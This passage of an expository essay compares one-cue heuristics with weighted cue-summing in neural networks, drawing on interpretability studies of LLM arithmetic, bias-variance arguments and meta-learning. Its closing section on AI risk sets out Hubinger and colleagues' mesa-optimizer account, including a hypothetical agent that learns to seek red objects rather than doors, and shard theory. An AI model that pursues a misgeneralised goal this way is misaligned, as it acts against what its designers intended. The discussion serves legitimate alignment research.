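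Suppose a fifth neuron becomes active by mistake and adds 1.5 points to every number ending in 7. This is now the largest single contribution, and it favours 157 over 158, so a rule that used only the largest contribution would select 157. The sum still selects 158, by 4 to 3.5, because the two smaller contributions that favour 158 over 157 together outweigh the mistaken one.

Adding up neurons' contributions doesn't guarantee such compensation, since a single neuron could decide each answer if the weights differed enough in size. The experiments with disabled neurons count against this. Disabling a whole family of neurons with the same pattern left most answers correct, partly because other patterns still favoured the correct answers.

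The model's mistakes are also consistent with it adding up the neurons' contributions. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more of the pattern neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. If every neuron counted equally, as cues do in tallying, the model should have done better on problems where more neurons applied. The bag of heuristics is therefore closer to the weighted additive rule than to tallying, and much further from take-the-best.

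### Legal moves in Othello

Nikankin and colleagues mention concurrent work on Othello-GPT, which also seems to use many simple rules. Othello-GPT is a small eight-layer network that learned to predict which moves are legal in the board game Othello by training on random games. Players capture pieces by enclosing them in a line, so the legal moves depend on who owns each piece on the board.

A person would replay the game and update the board after each move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps. The network's eight layers are too few for that. Researchers who examined the network found evidence that it applies many local rules in parallel. Under one rule, if someone has just played on A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct its errors. The researchers could not rule out that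 the network also contains a compact general algorithm.

The network's top prediction is an illegal move in about one in 10,000 cases. A bag of fallible rules can therefore be very reliable if the rules correct one another's errors. A rule that stops at the first cue can't be corrected by other cues in this way.

### Rough size and exact remainders

Other researchers describe the arithmetic in language models as more organised than a bag of heuristics. *Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly work out exact remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also described two parallel paths. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises these as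 coarse and fine-grained processing of numbers.

Two such paths can produce an exact answer even if neither could alone. For 47 + 38, suppose a rough path adds one point to every number from 80 to 89 and a precise path adds one point to every number ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so 85 gets two points and every other number gets one or none. If the rough path were slightly off and favoured 86 to 95, the model would answer 95, which is wrong by exactly ten.

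Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and argued that models use a definite algorithm. Two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in Nikankin and colleagues' study. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a combination of nine values:

a, and cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

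Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. The straight-line value a and the circles together form a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. On the ten-step circle each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

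Kantamneni and Tegmark swapped activations to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they used GPT-J's own representation of the right number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial. Removing the helix damaged addition about as much as removing the whole representation.

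The evidence is weaker outside addition and subtraction. A general-purpose statistical summary of the representation worked better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the models may use additional structure for these tasks.

### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels. For example, a neuron that is active when a sum ends in 8 follows a simple pattern in Nikankin and colleagues' classification, but it could equally be reading one position on the ten-step circle.

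Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) supports this reading. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a group of neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by their remainders. The neurons fall into clusters that work in parallel, one for each circle. The model uses the same neurons for calendar questions. Asked which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire could change the month in the answer by shifting the positions on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to many times their natural size. It calls its account incomplete for that reason.

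Even with the circles, the network can settle on an answer by addition. A simple method would be for each circle to add cos(2π(s − c) / T) to the score of a candidate answer c, where s is the true sum. For 6 + 8, three candidates would score as follows:

| Circle | 14 | 15 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| T = 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| T = 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
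| Total | 4 | 1.12 | 3.81 |

The largest circle barely distinguishes 14 from 15, and the smaller ones don't distinguish 14 from 24 at all. Goodfire suggests that the small circles exist because the large one is imprecise. Each circle, like each pattern in the bag of heuristics, is a narrow source of evidence, and only the total identifies the answer.

The dispute is therefore about whether the parts follow a common plan, not whether the models add up evidence. The simplicity of the parts cannot settle this. The adding circuit in a pocket calculator also consists of small gates that each test a few binary digits, but nobody calls it a bag of heuristics, because together the gates give the right answer for every input. The language models make errors. On sums of two numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.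 A set of rules that misses some cases would explain these errors, but so would a Clock algorithm carried out imprecisely.

### The same sums in words and code

A general procedure for addition should work the same way whatever the problem's format. Naganna and colleagues tested this with three Llama models and three formats: symbols, word problems and Python code. The format affected the models' accuracy. Llama 3-8B solved 75.4% of multiplications in symbols, 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code.

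The researchers identified the most important neurons for each of the three formats, then kept only those that made all three lists. These shared neurons were enough for nearly all of the model's performance in addition and subtraction, as long as the attention heads and the first half of the network remained intact. Disabling the shared neurons sharply reduced performance.

Next, the researchers took problems that the model solved in one format but not in symbols. They copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

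The result shows that the later parts of the network can use these activations in either format. It is weaker evidence that the neurons reach the answer by the same steps in both formats, because the activations copied from the successful run already carry information about the right result. For instance, copying the activation of a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 also copies the information that the result is in that range.

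Classifying the neurons by pattern gives more mixed results. A neuron can follow several kinds of pattern at once, and only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3-8B followed exactly the same kinds in all three formats. This figure was 53.9% for addition but only 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher. The number of kinds that two formats had in common, divided by the number found in either, averaged 0.75. Many neurons therefore keep part of their role across formats, which is less than one would expect of a fixed step in an algorithm but more than one would expect of rules learned separately for each format.

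### Is one job per neuron normal?

Arithmetic might be unusual in having neurons with such clear roles. For years, many researchers thought that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is the natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. So researchers often trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into features that are easier to interpret.

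Several studies from 2026 revise this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as sparse autoencoder features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. These figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

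How narrow a neuron seems also depends on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it adds to the total. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

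They also found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. This resembles the arithmetic results, where the other patterns often made up for the loss of one. Models thus seem to commonly add together the outputs of many narrow parts outside arithmetic too. But a neuron with one job need not follow a rule as simple as "the result is even". For example, recognising a reference to the Titanic may take a lot of earlier computation.

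### Thousands of neurons for one word

A circuit can have as little as 1.5% of the neurons in a layer simply because the network is large, so the small share doesn't make it frugal. The circuit has 3,200 neurons for each operation, whereas take-the-best often needs only one or two cues.

The number and the share can move in opposite directions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept the most active 7.8% of neurons in the experts that a mixture-of-experts model selected, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

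inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9% limit to compare 23 models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. In all four families of standard models, the larger models needed more.

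| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per word or fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Neither the share nor the number of neurons measures how frugally the model uses information. The network computes each neuron's value from the input, so a neuron is not itself a cue in the input, and a thousand neurons might all respond to the same two numbers. Addition and subtraction require both numbers, because changing either one changes the answer. A model that adds correctly therefore uses all the relevant information, however few of its neurons are active.

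The small share doesn't save computation either, because the researchers had to run the model and compute every candidate neuron's activation before they could pick the most active ones for each word.

The experiments do show that most of the weak activations together have only a modest effect on the model's predictions. But thousands of neurons remain, and the others combined can still outweigh the strongest one. Researchers could measure how often this happens by counting the words where the largest contribution favours one prediction and the sum of the others favours a different one.

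## When scarce data or costly complexity favours one-cue rules

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that take-the-best saves effort and can also be more accurate than methods that use every cue, which they call a less-is-more effect. They say this happens because it is hard to estimate from a small sample how much weight each cue deserves. Networks also learn from samples, so the same problem might lead them to rules that use few cues.

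### Prediction contests

The best-known evidence comes from a contest that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999 with 20 real datasets. The tasks included predicting which of two houses sold for more and which of two mammals sleeps longer. The datasets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 18 cues, and the researchers split every numerical cue at the median to make it a yes/no cue. On new comparisons, take-the-best was right 71% of the time, a rule with equal weights 69%, and multiple regression 68%. Regression fits all its weights together, so it could match the data in more ways than either simple rule.

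In 2003, Nick Chater and three colleagues ran a similar contest with stronger rivals, including a small feed-forward neural network. According to Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Chater's group found that simplicity helped mainly when the methods had little data to learn from. But the contest scored each method on the whole dataset, including the examples it had trained on, which favours methods that fit their training examples closely. When later re-analyses, including one by Gigerenzer and Brighton, counted only new cases, take-the-best beat all its rivals.

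Parpart, Jones and Love show in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that the amount of data can change which method predicts better. They reanalysed the house prices from the 1999 contest, which cover 22 houses, or 231 pairs, with ten cues for each house, such as the number of bedrooms. After learning from 20 pairs, take-the-best predicted the remaining pairs better than regression did, but regression was better after 100 pairs.

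### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard result from statistics. Imagine training a method on many different samples from the same source. The average squared error of its predictions on new cases then has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the true value. The variance is how much its predictions change from one training sample to another. The noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

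Suppose the best weight for a cue is 0.6. One method always uses 0.5, so it has a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 and no variance. Another method estimates the weight from n examples, with no bias but a variance of 1/n. With 20 examples, its expected squared error is 0.05, five times that of the fixed weight. The two methods have the same expected error at 100 examples, and at 1,000 the estimate's error is 0.001.

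Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that variance makes up most of the error when data are sparse or noisy, and that heuristics do well because they keep variance low. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) uses this argument against the traditional view that heuristics are second-best because they give up accuracy to save effort.

Correlated cues make the problem worse for regression because their separate contributions are harder to estimate. If two cues have a correlation of r, the variance of each fitted weight is 1 / (1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, or about 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. Take-the-best avoids this problem because it estimates the validity of each cue separately.

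Parpart and Schulz (2018), in *Is covariance ignorance responsible for the success of heuristics?*, conclude that the advantage of take-the-best comes from relying on a single cue when redundancy is high. They tested whether ignoring correlations explains its success by varying only the correlation among the cues. As the cues became more redundant, take-the-best improved, while regression, tallying and naive Bayes, the sum that weights each cue by log(v / (1 − v)), got worse. Tallying and naive Bayes also ignore correlations, but they add the cues up and so count repeated evidence more than once.

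This finding supports one-cue decisions in particular, whereas low variance favours any rigid rule. Tallying with known cue directions has no variance because it learns nothing from the data, while take-the-best still has to learn the order of its cues.

### Tallying as the limit of a strong prior

Parpart and colleagues dispute the idea that discarding information is ever the best policy. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

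Σ (outcome − prediction)² + θ Σ w²

The first term is the error on the training examples. The second is a penalty on large weights, and a larger θ pulls all the weights closer to zero. The penalty has the same effect as a prior, which is a belief about the weights before seeing any data. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation η, and θ = σ² / η², where σ² is the variance of the noise. A narrow curve is a strong prior, which takes a lot of data to overcome.

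Their variant, the half-ridge model, also assumes that the direction of each cue is known, for instance that a higher league position does not make a soccer team less likely to win. The model therefore removes the half of the bell curve where the weights have the wrong sign.

A single cue that is uncorrelated with the others shows what happens as the prior gets stronger. Suppose the cue pointed to the right option R times and the wrong one W times in the training comparisons, and set σ² to 1. Before the cut-off, the model's belief about the weight after seeing the data is a bell curve with

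mean = (R − W) / (R + W + 1/η²)

variance = 1 / (R + W + 1/η²)

When η is very small, 1/η² is much larger than the counts, so the mean is close to (R − W)η² and the standard deviation is close to η. Halving η divides the mean by four but the standard deviation only by two, so the mean becomes negligible compared with the standard deviation as η approaches zero. The curve is then close to a bell curve centred on zero, and cutting off its negative half leaves an average weight of η√(2/π), or about 0.8η.

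The weights no longer depend on R and W, so every cue has the same weight whatever its record. A choice between two options depends only on the ratios of the weights, and these all equal 1, so the model has become tallying.

The table applies the formulas to two cues that each distinguished the options in 20 comparisons. The first was right 18 times, a validity of 0.9, and the second was right 12 times, a validity of 0.6.

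| Strength of the prior (1/η²) | Weight of the 0.9 cue | Weight of the 0.6 cue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.147 | 0.086 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0086 | 0.0081 | 1.06 |

In the middle row, the better cue still gets more weight, but the difference is smaller than the 20 comparisons alone would give. This is what Parpart and colleagues mean by down-weighting information instead of ignoring it.

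Lasso regression uses a different penalty, which was considered because it might lead to take-the-best. It penalises the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, and often sets many weights to exactly zero. But when the cue directions are known, it too converges to tallying as the penalty grows.

### Take-the-best needs an extra rule

Parpart and colleagues built a second model to get take-the-best. It has one output for each cue. All the outputs have the same target answer, and every cue connects to every output. The penalty applies only to the connections between a cue and other cues' outputs.

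With no penalty, all the outputs give the same prediction as ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong one, each output depends on its own cue alone, with a weight of

(R − W) / (R + W) = 2v − 1

where v is the cue's validity. For validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. When the model compares City A, which has only the first cue, with City B, which has the other three, the outputs are 0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. A positive output favours A.

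A separate decision rule then turns the outputs into a choice. Using only the output furthest from zero gives take-the-best, which picks A. Counting the signs gives tallying, which picks B by 3 to 1. Adding the outputs would also favour B, with a total of −0.4.

The strong prior therefore explains only why take-the-best ignores correlations. The researchers chose the decision rule to prevent take-the-best from trading cues off, and a learner with the same prior and a different decision rule would be compensatory. Tallying can be derived without a specially chosen decision rule.

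### Intermediate priors in the 20 datasets

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest. The models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and predicted the rest, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data. (Two datasets were too small for the largest training set.)

The half-ridge model was most accurate with a prior of intermediate strength in all 20 datasets, at every training size. Tallying was less accurate than even the version with zero prior strength, which is regression with the correct sign for each cue. There was no less-is-more effect, because this regression could not get a cue's direction wrong.

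The second model has to learn the directions, and with 10 or 20 training comparisons the effect returned. Tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 datasets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. The difference between the two models suggests that simple rules beat regression partly because regression gets some directions wrong. Intermediate priors again did best in all 20 datasets under the tallying rule, and usually did best under the take-the-best rule.

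Parpart and colleagues conclude that the best solution combines all the relevant information with a suitable prior. On this view, heuristics perform well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment. Regression does badly on small samples because it has no such assumptions and so fits the noise in the data.

### Finding and paying for a prior

A defender of heuristics can reply that someone has to find the suitable prior. Parpart and colleagues chose the prior strength for each dataset that gave the best accuracy on the test comparisons. Someone who has seen ten comparisons and must now decide has no such test set. That person could hold back a few of the ten to compare strengths, but so few cases would give an unreliable answer, and trying each strength takes more work.

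Binz and colleagues report a more general form of this objection from Gigerenzer and Todd. Working out the best way to limit a calculation can take at least as much effort as the full calculation, which defeats the purpose. Parpart and colleagues allow for this possibility, suggesting that the brain may use heuristics because intermediate models are too hard to compute, although it may also have a practical way to compute them.

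One cheap source of a prior is a heuristic. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, first fit tallying or take-the-best to the training data, then run a regression that penalises departures from the fitted rule. In its basic form, the regression minimises

Σ (outcome − prediction)² + θ Σ (w − w₀)²

where w₀ is the weight that the heuristic would give the cue. Ordinary ridge regression is the case in which every w₀ is zero. For tallying, all the w₀ have the same size. For take-the-best, they double with each step up the cue order, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, which makes them noncompensatory. Enough data can move the weights away from either starting point.

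On the same 20 datasets, with 50 training comparisons each, both versions were accurate at every penalty strength. Ridge regression did worse at high penalties, where it pulled the weights towards zero. A prior made by shuffling the weights from an ordinary regression also performed poorly, so a non-zero starting point is not enough on its own. Choosing θ badly therefore reduces accuracy less when the prior is a heuristic. This answers part of the objection, although someone still has to fit both the heuristic and the regression.

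For a network, most of the search for a prior happens before the decision. Engineers choose the design and the penalties, and training on earlier tasks can supply assumptions for later ones. As with the rest of training, the effort per decision becomes small if the network is used enough.

### Networks with more parameters than examples

Networks with more parameters than training examples often predict new cases well, and making them larger often improves them. The bias–variance account seems to imply that they should fail, because they can usually fit every training example exactly, including the noise, so their variance should be enormous.

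Part of the explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the training examples, and training is more likely to reach some than others. In a simple weighted sum, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This acts as a mild prior in favour of small weights, even without an explicit penalty on large ones.

A small example shows how more parameters can help. Suppose the true rule gives two inputs a weight of 0.5 each, and a learner sees two examples:

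| Example | Input 1 | Input 2 | True value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.8 |

With two weights, the only setting that fits both observations exactly is 3 for the first input and −2 for the second. Modest noise has made these weights badly wrong. For a new case with inputs of 2 and 1, they predict 4, but the true value is 1.5.

With a third, irrelevant input that is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, many settings fit exactly. The one with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.51, 0.49 and −0.25, so the extra weight absorbs most of the noise. The prediction for the new case is 1.51 if the third input is 0 and 1.26 if it is 1, which is still much closer than 4.

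This is why error on new cases can rise as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, then fall again as the network grows further, a pattern called double descent. The second fall is not guaranteed, because the extra weights have to absorb the noise without disturbing predictions elsewhere. Deep networks are also more complicated than a weighted sum, and nobody has a complete theory of which solution their training selects.

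The formula for bias and variance still holds for large networks, but more parameters do not always mean more variance. Accuracy on small samples requires good assumptions about the task, and having few parameters is only one way to build them in. The success of large networks therefore removes one reason to expect them to become frugal. But it does not show that they combine many cues, because a network with billions of parameters can still base a decision on a single cue.

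### A network that pays for its complexity

Small standard networks overfitted in contests with few examples. In 2006, Brighton suggested that meta-learning might solve the problem. In meta-learning, a system practises on many related tasks until it can learn a new one quickly. Binz and colleagues built such a system and penalised it for complexity, to see whether heuristics would emerge without anyone programming them in.

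The system is a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal record as it reads a sequence. Each task consists of ten comparisons between two options with four numerical features, whose relative importance changes from task to task. After each choice, the network receives the correct answer and updates its estimate of each feature's weight. A fixed formula multiplies the difference between the options on each feature by that feature's estimated weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

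During training, the network practised on millions of randomly generated tasks. Its training objective was to minimise

prediction loss + β × description length

The description length is the amount of information needed to specify the network's parameters. To measure it, Binz and colleagues added noise to the parameters. A parameter that still works when very noisy needs little precision, so it takes little information to store, and one that the network can do without takes almost none. The factor β sets how heavily description length counts relative to prediction loss. At their setting of 0.01, an extra 100 units of description length must reduce the prediction loss by more than one unit to be worthwhile.

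They trained separate networks for three kinds of environment:

| What the network can rely on | Weights with the price | Weights without the price |
|---|---|---|
| Features appear in order of importance | Nearly all weight on one feature | Some tendency towards one feature at first, then several features |
| Higher values are always better | Nearly equal weights | Some tendency towards equal weights at first, then unequal ones |
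| Neither | Graded weights, which vary from task to task | Graded weights, which vary from task to task |

Binz and colleagues classified the weights mainly by their Gini coefficient, which can reach 0.75 with four features. They also checked that the networks in the first two rows made predictions close to those of the matching heuristic.

The pattern probably arises because a known order or direction lets the network build much of the answer into its parameters. If the most important feature always comes first, the network only has to learn whether high values of it are good or bad. If high values are always good, equal weights work fairly well without any feedback. When neither holds, fixed weights are useless, and the network needs the extra complexity of a mechanism that learns from feedback.

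The networks with no penalty for complexity isolate the effect of scarce data. Their choices were closer to the heuristics in the first comparisons of a task, when they had seen little feedback, and became less so as feedback accumulated. Binz and colleagues conclude that justifying heuristics requires limited resources as well as adaptation to the environment.

With the penalty, the network learns a one-cue policy, but it does not follow the steps of take-the-best. It always computes a weighted sum of all four features, with weights close to zero on three of them. It does not search for a cue or stop when it finds one. If the options tied on the first feature, it would not turn to the second, though exact ties are rare with continuous values. The penalty that produced this policy applied to storage, not to the number of cues.

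### Do people adapt in the same way?

Binz and colleagues gave students the same kinds of task, presented as a sports competition between aliens. Each student made 300 choices, ten in each of 30 tasks, and information about the aliens was free.

In the first experiment, 28 students knew the features' order of importance, and a one-cue rule best described the choices of 23. In the second, 24 students knew that higher values were always better, and equal weighting best described the choices of all of them. In the third, 27 students knew neither, and the researchers reduced the number of features to two because many students had struggled with four. The network penalized for complexity best described the choices of 22 of these students, using a weighted combination of both features.

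The results suggest that information about the cues can lead people to one-cue rules even when they can freely look at the other cues. In the first two experiments, students whose choices fitted a higher penalty on complexity also tended to answer faster (correlations of −0.42 and −0.36). A simpler rule may thus save people time as well as storage, whereas it would not save time in a standard network.

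### Why a price resembles a shortage of data

Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, had used a similar price in an earlier study, and their mathematics connects the two conditions that favour simple rules. The total prediction loss grows with the number of training examples N, whereas the description length of the network does not. Multiplying the description length by β therefore has the same effect on the best solution as dividing the number of examples by β:

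effective number of examples = N / β

For instance, a network trained on 4,000 examples with a complexity penalty of 4 should favour the same solution as one trained on 1,000 similar examples with a penalty of 1. Raising the penalty and reducing the data both make a complicated rule harder to justify. The two training objectives are equivalent, but real training runs may match only approximately.

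Binz and Endres tested their networks on a gambling task with two options whose average payoffs are unknown. A good player sometimes tries the option that looks worse to learn more about it. Networks with a very high complexity penalty mostly picked the option with the higher estimated payoff. Networks with lower penalties earned more, and their choices depended more on uncertainty about the payoffs. The set of networks with different penalties explained the choices of 42 out of 44 people better than a rule based on estimated payoffs alone. The penalty thus favoured simpler rules in this task too, but a simple rule for exploration is not necessarily a one-cue rule.

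### A simple policy inside a complex one

A network need not be either simple or complex throughout. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained a system with two recurrent networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. One learns a reference policy and pays for its complexity. The other learns the policy that controls behaviour and pays for departing from the reference policy. Together they maximise

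reward − λ × (complexity of the reference policy + departure from it)

where λ sets the overall price. The reference policy comes to cover the most common situations in a simple way, and the controlling policy overrides it where the extra reward is worth the penalty.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried this on the task from Binz and colleagues, under the conditions in which people had used a single cue, and the system also used one. When they reduced the penalty for departing from the reference policy, the system's choices became compensatory, but the reference policy still relied on one cue. The system's policy differed more from the reference policy when its choice departed from the one-cue rule.

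The same system can therefore contain a one-cue policy and produce compensatory choices. An experimenter would have to examine both the choices and the reference network to find the simple policy and describe the behaviour correctly. People in Bröder's stock-market experiments likewise used take-the-best less when extra information paid better.

The penalty on complexity can also improve learning. Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents to reach one set of goals in a simulated maze, then gave them new goals. The agent with the penalty found the shortest routes to the new goals after fewer attempts than an agent without it. This fits the case for strong priors, because assumptions from earlier tasks are most useful when an agent has little experience with the new one.

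### Does ordinary training impose a comparable price?

Ordinary training usually doesn't explicitly penalize description length, but many engineers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights rather than the use of many cues.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours spreading weight across redundant cues. Suppose 100 inputs always have the same value. Putting a weight of 1 on one of them gives a sum of squares of 1. Giving each a weight of 0.01 produces the same output with a sum of squares of 0.01. A network trained this way would use all 100 copies, whereas take-the-best would use one.

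Weight decay has a less simple effect in a network with several layers. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have a combined length L (the square root of their sum of squares) and its outgoing weight has size b. Its contribution to the output scales with L × b. If the neuron's nonlinear function replaces negative totals with zero, L can be reduced and b increased by the same factor without changing that contribution. For a given contribution, the lowest possible value of L² + b² is 2 × L × b, so the penalty grows in proportion to the contribution, as in the lasso, and can drive entire neurons to zero. Within each remaining neuron, spreading weight over redundant inputs still gives a smaller penalty. Weight decay can therefore encourage a network to rely on few features, each of which combines many inputs.

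Dropout, another common technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons or inputs during training. This discourages a network from depending on a single one, because any of them may be missing. In the experiments by Binz and colleagues, by contrast, training adjusts the amount of noise on each parameter and penalises precision.

Ordinary training can favour simplicity even without an explicit penalty for complexity, as in the classifiers that relied on the simplest feature when other features would have served equally well. But this preference does not always lead to one-cue rules. The networks that Binz and colleagues trained without a penalty had only a weak tendency to rely on one cue, although they had the same design as the penalised networks and trained on the same kinds of task. This comparison covers only one design and artificial tasks with four features, so it cannot establish what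 happens in a large language model.

Large language models are pretrained on trillions of words, and with more training text, a complicated rule's better predictions can more easily outweigh a fixed penalty for complexity. Data is more likely to be scarce for rare facts, or when engineers adapt a model to a new task with a few hundred examples. Even then, the model's assumptions from earlier training could favour combining many cues as easily as relying on one.

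Engineers do have to account for storage when they deploy a model. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits. But they often reduce the precision after training and try to keep the model's outputs the same, so a model that weighs many cues should mostly continue to do so. If training itself penalises storage use, it can change the network's policy to save storage.

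An experimenter could measure the effect by training copies of one network with different complexity penalties and different amounts of data, then testing them on pairs like City A and City B. If the penalty alone produces one-cue decisions, copies with a high penalty should pick City A even after long training. If scarce data is enough, copies with no penalty should pick City A after few examples and switch to City B as they see more.

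## Trade-offs, planning and whether a policy maximises

In debates about AI risk, people who call a trained network a collection of heuristics usually mean that it responds to situations in ways that worked during training, without predicting the results of its actions. They are seldom talking about how many cues it uses. Some infer from this lack of prediction that the network will not behave like a maximiser, a system that does whatever best achieves its goal, including things its designers never wanted.

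A network can combine many cues without planning, and a network that plans may still pursue different goals in different situations. Someone who has take-the-best in mind might nevertheless take the evidence on trade-offs as a sign of maximising, because many trained networks add up a large number of cues and choose the option with the highest total.

### Heuristics as the opposite of planning

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a shape that works. Similarly, gradient descent searches for good weights, and the network it produces may be only a set of "highly-tuned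 heuristics". If the network also runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer.

A mesa-optimizer may search for the wrong thing. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red objects instead of doors. In a new maze with blue doors, it would then skilfully navigate to red objects that aren't doors. An agent that had only learned a set of turns would be more likely to get lost.

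Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when training would favour a planner. Suppose that training can apply a total optimisation effort of P, and that the network will face N situations that each need a different policy. Building a search ability takes f(x) of the effort but adds x in every situation. Training divides the rest among the situations:

effort per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

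Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search ability that adds 10 in every situation uses 200 of it. With 5 situations, training without search provides 200 per situation and training with search provides 170. With 100 situations, training without search provides 10 per situation and training with search provides 18. Search is better in this example when there are more than 20 situations, so varied environments should favour planning.

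They also expect a penalty on description length to favour planning, because a general search procedure takes less space to describe than a long list of responses. In Binz and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of penalty produced one-cue rules. Such a penalty could therefore make a network use fewer cues and also make it more likely to plan.

Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is another source of the idea that trained systems are bundles of context-triggered responses. A shard is an influence on decisions, strengthened by past rewards and activated by certain contexts. A child's juice shard, for instance, becomes active when juice is nearby. Filan (2023) introduced a podcast interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

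An agent made up of shards can still plan. In Pope and Turner's account, the active shards bid for and against plans, so the juice shard supports plans that it predicts will lead to juice. Weighing several bids is closer to a weighted sum than to take-the-best. Pope and Turner dispute that one fixed goal must lie behind all the agent's choices.

### Four combinations

Whether a system plans and whether it makes trade-offs are independent questions, and every combination of answers is possible.

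| | Does not plan | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| No trade-offs | A driver follows a police officer's signal over the traffic lights, and the lights over the signs | A route planner searches for the journey with the fewest changes and uses travel time only to break ties |
| Trade-offs | BagNet labels a photograph by adding up evidence from small patches | A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a weighted sum of material, king safety and other features |

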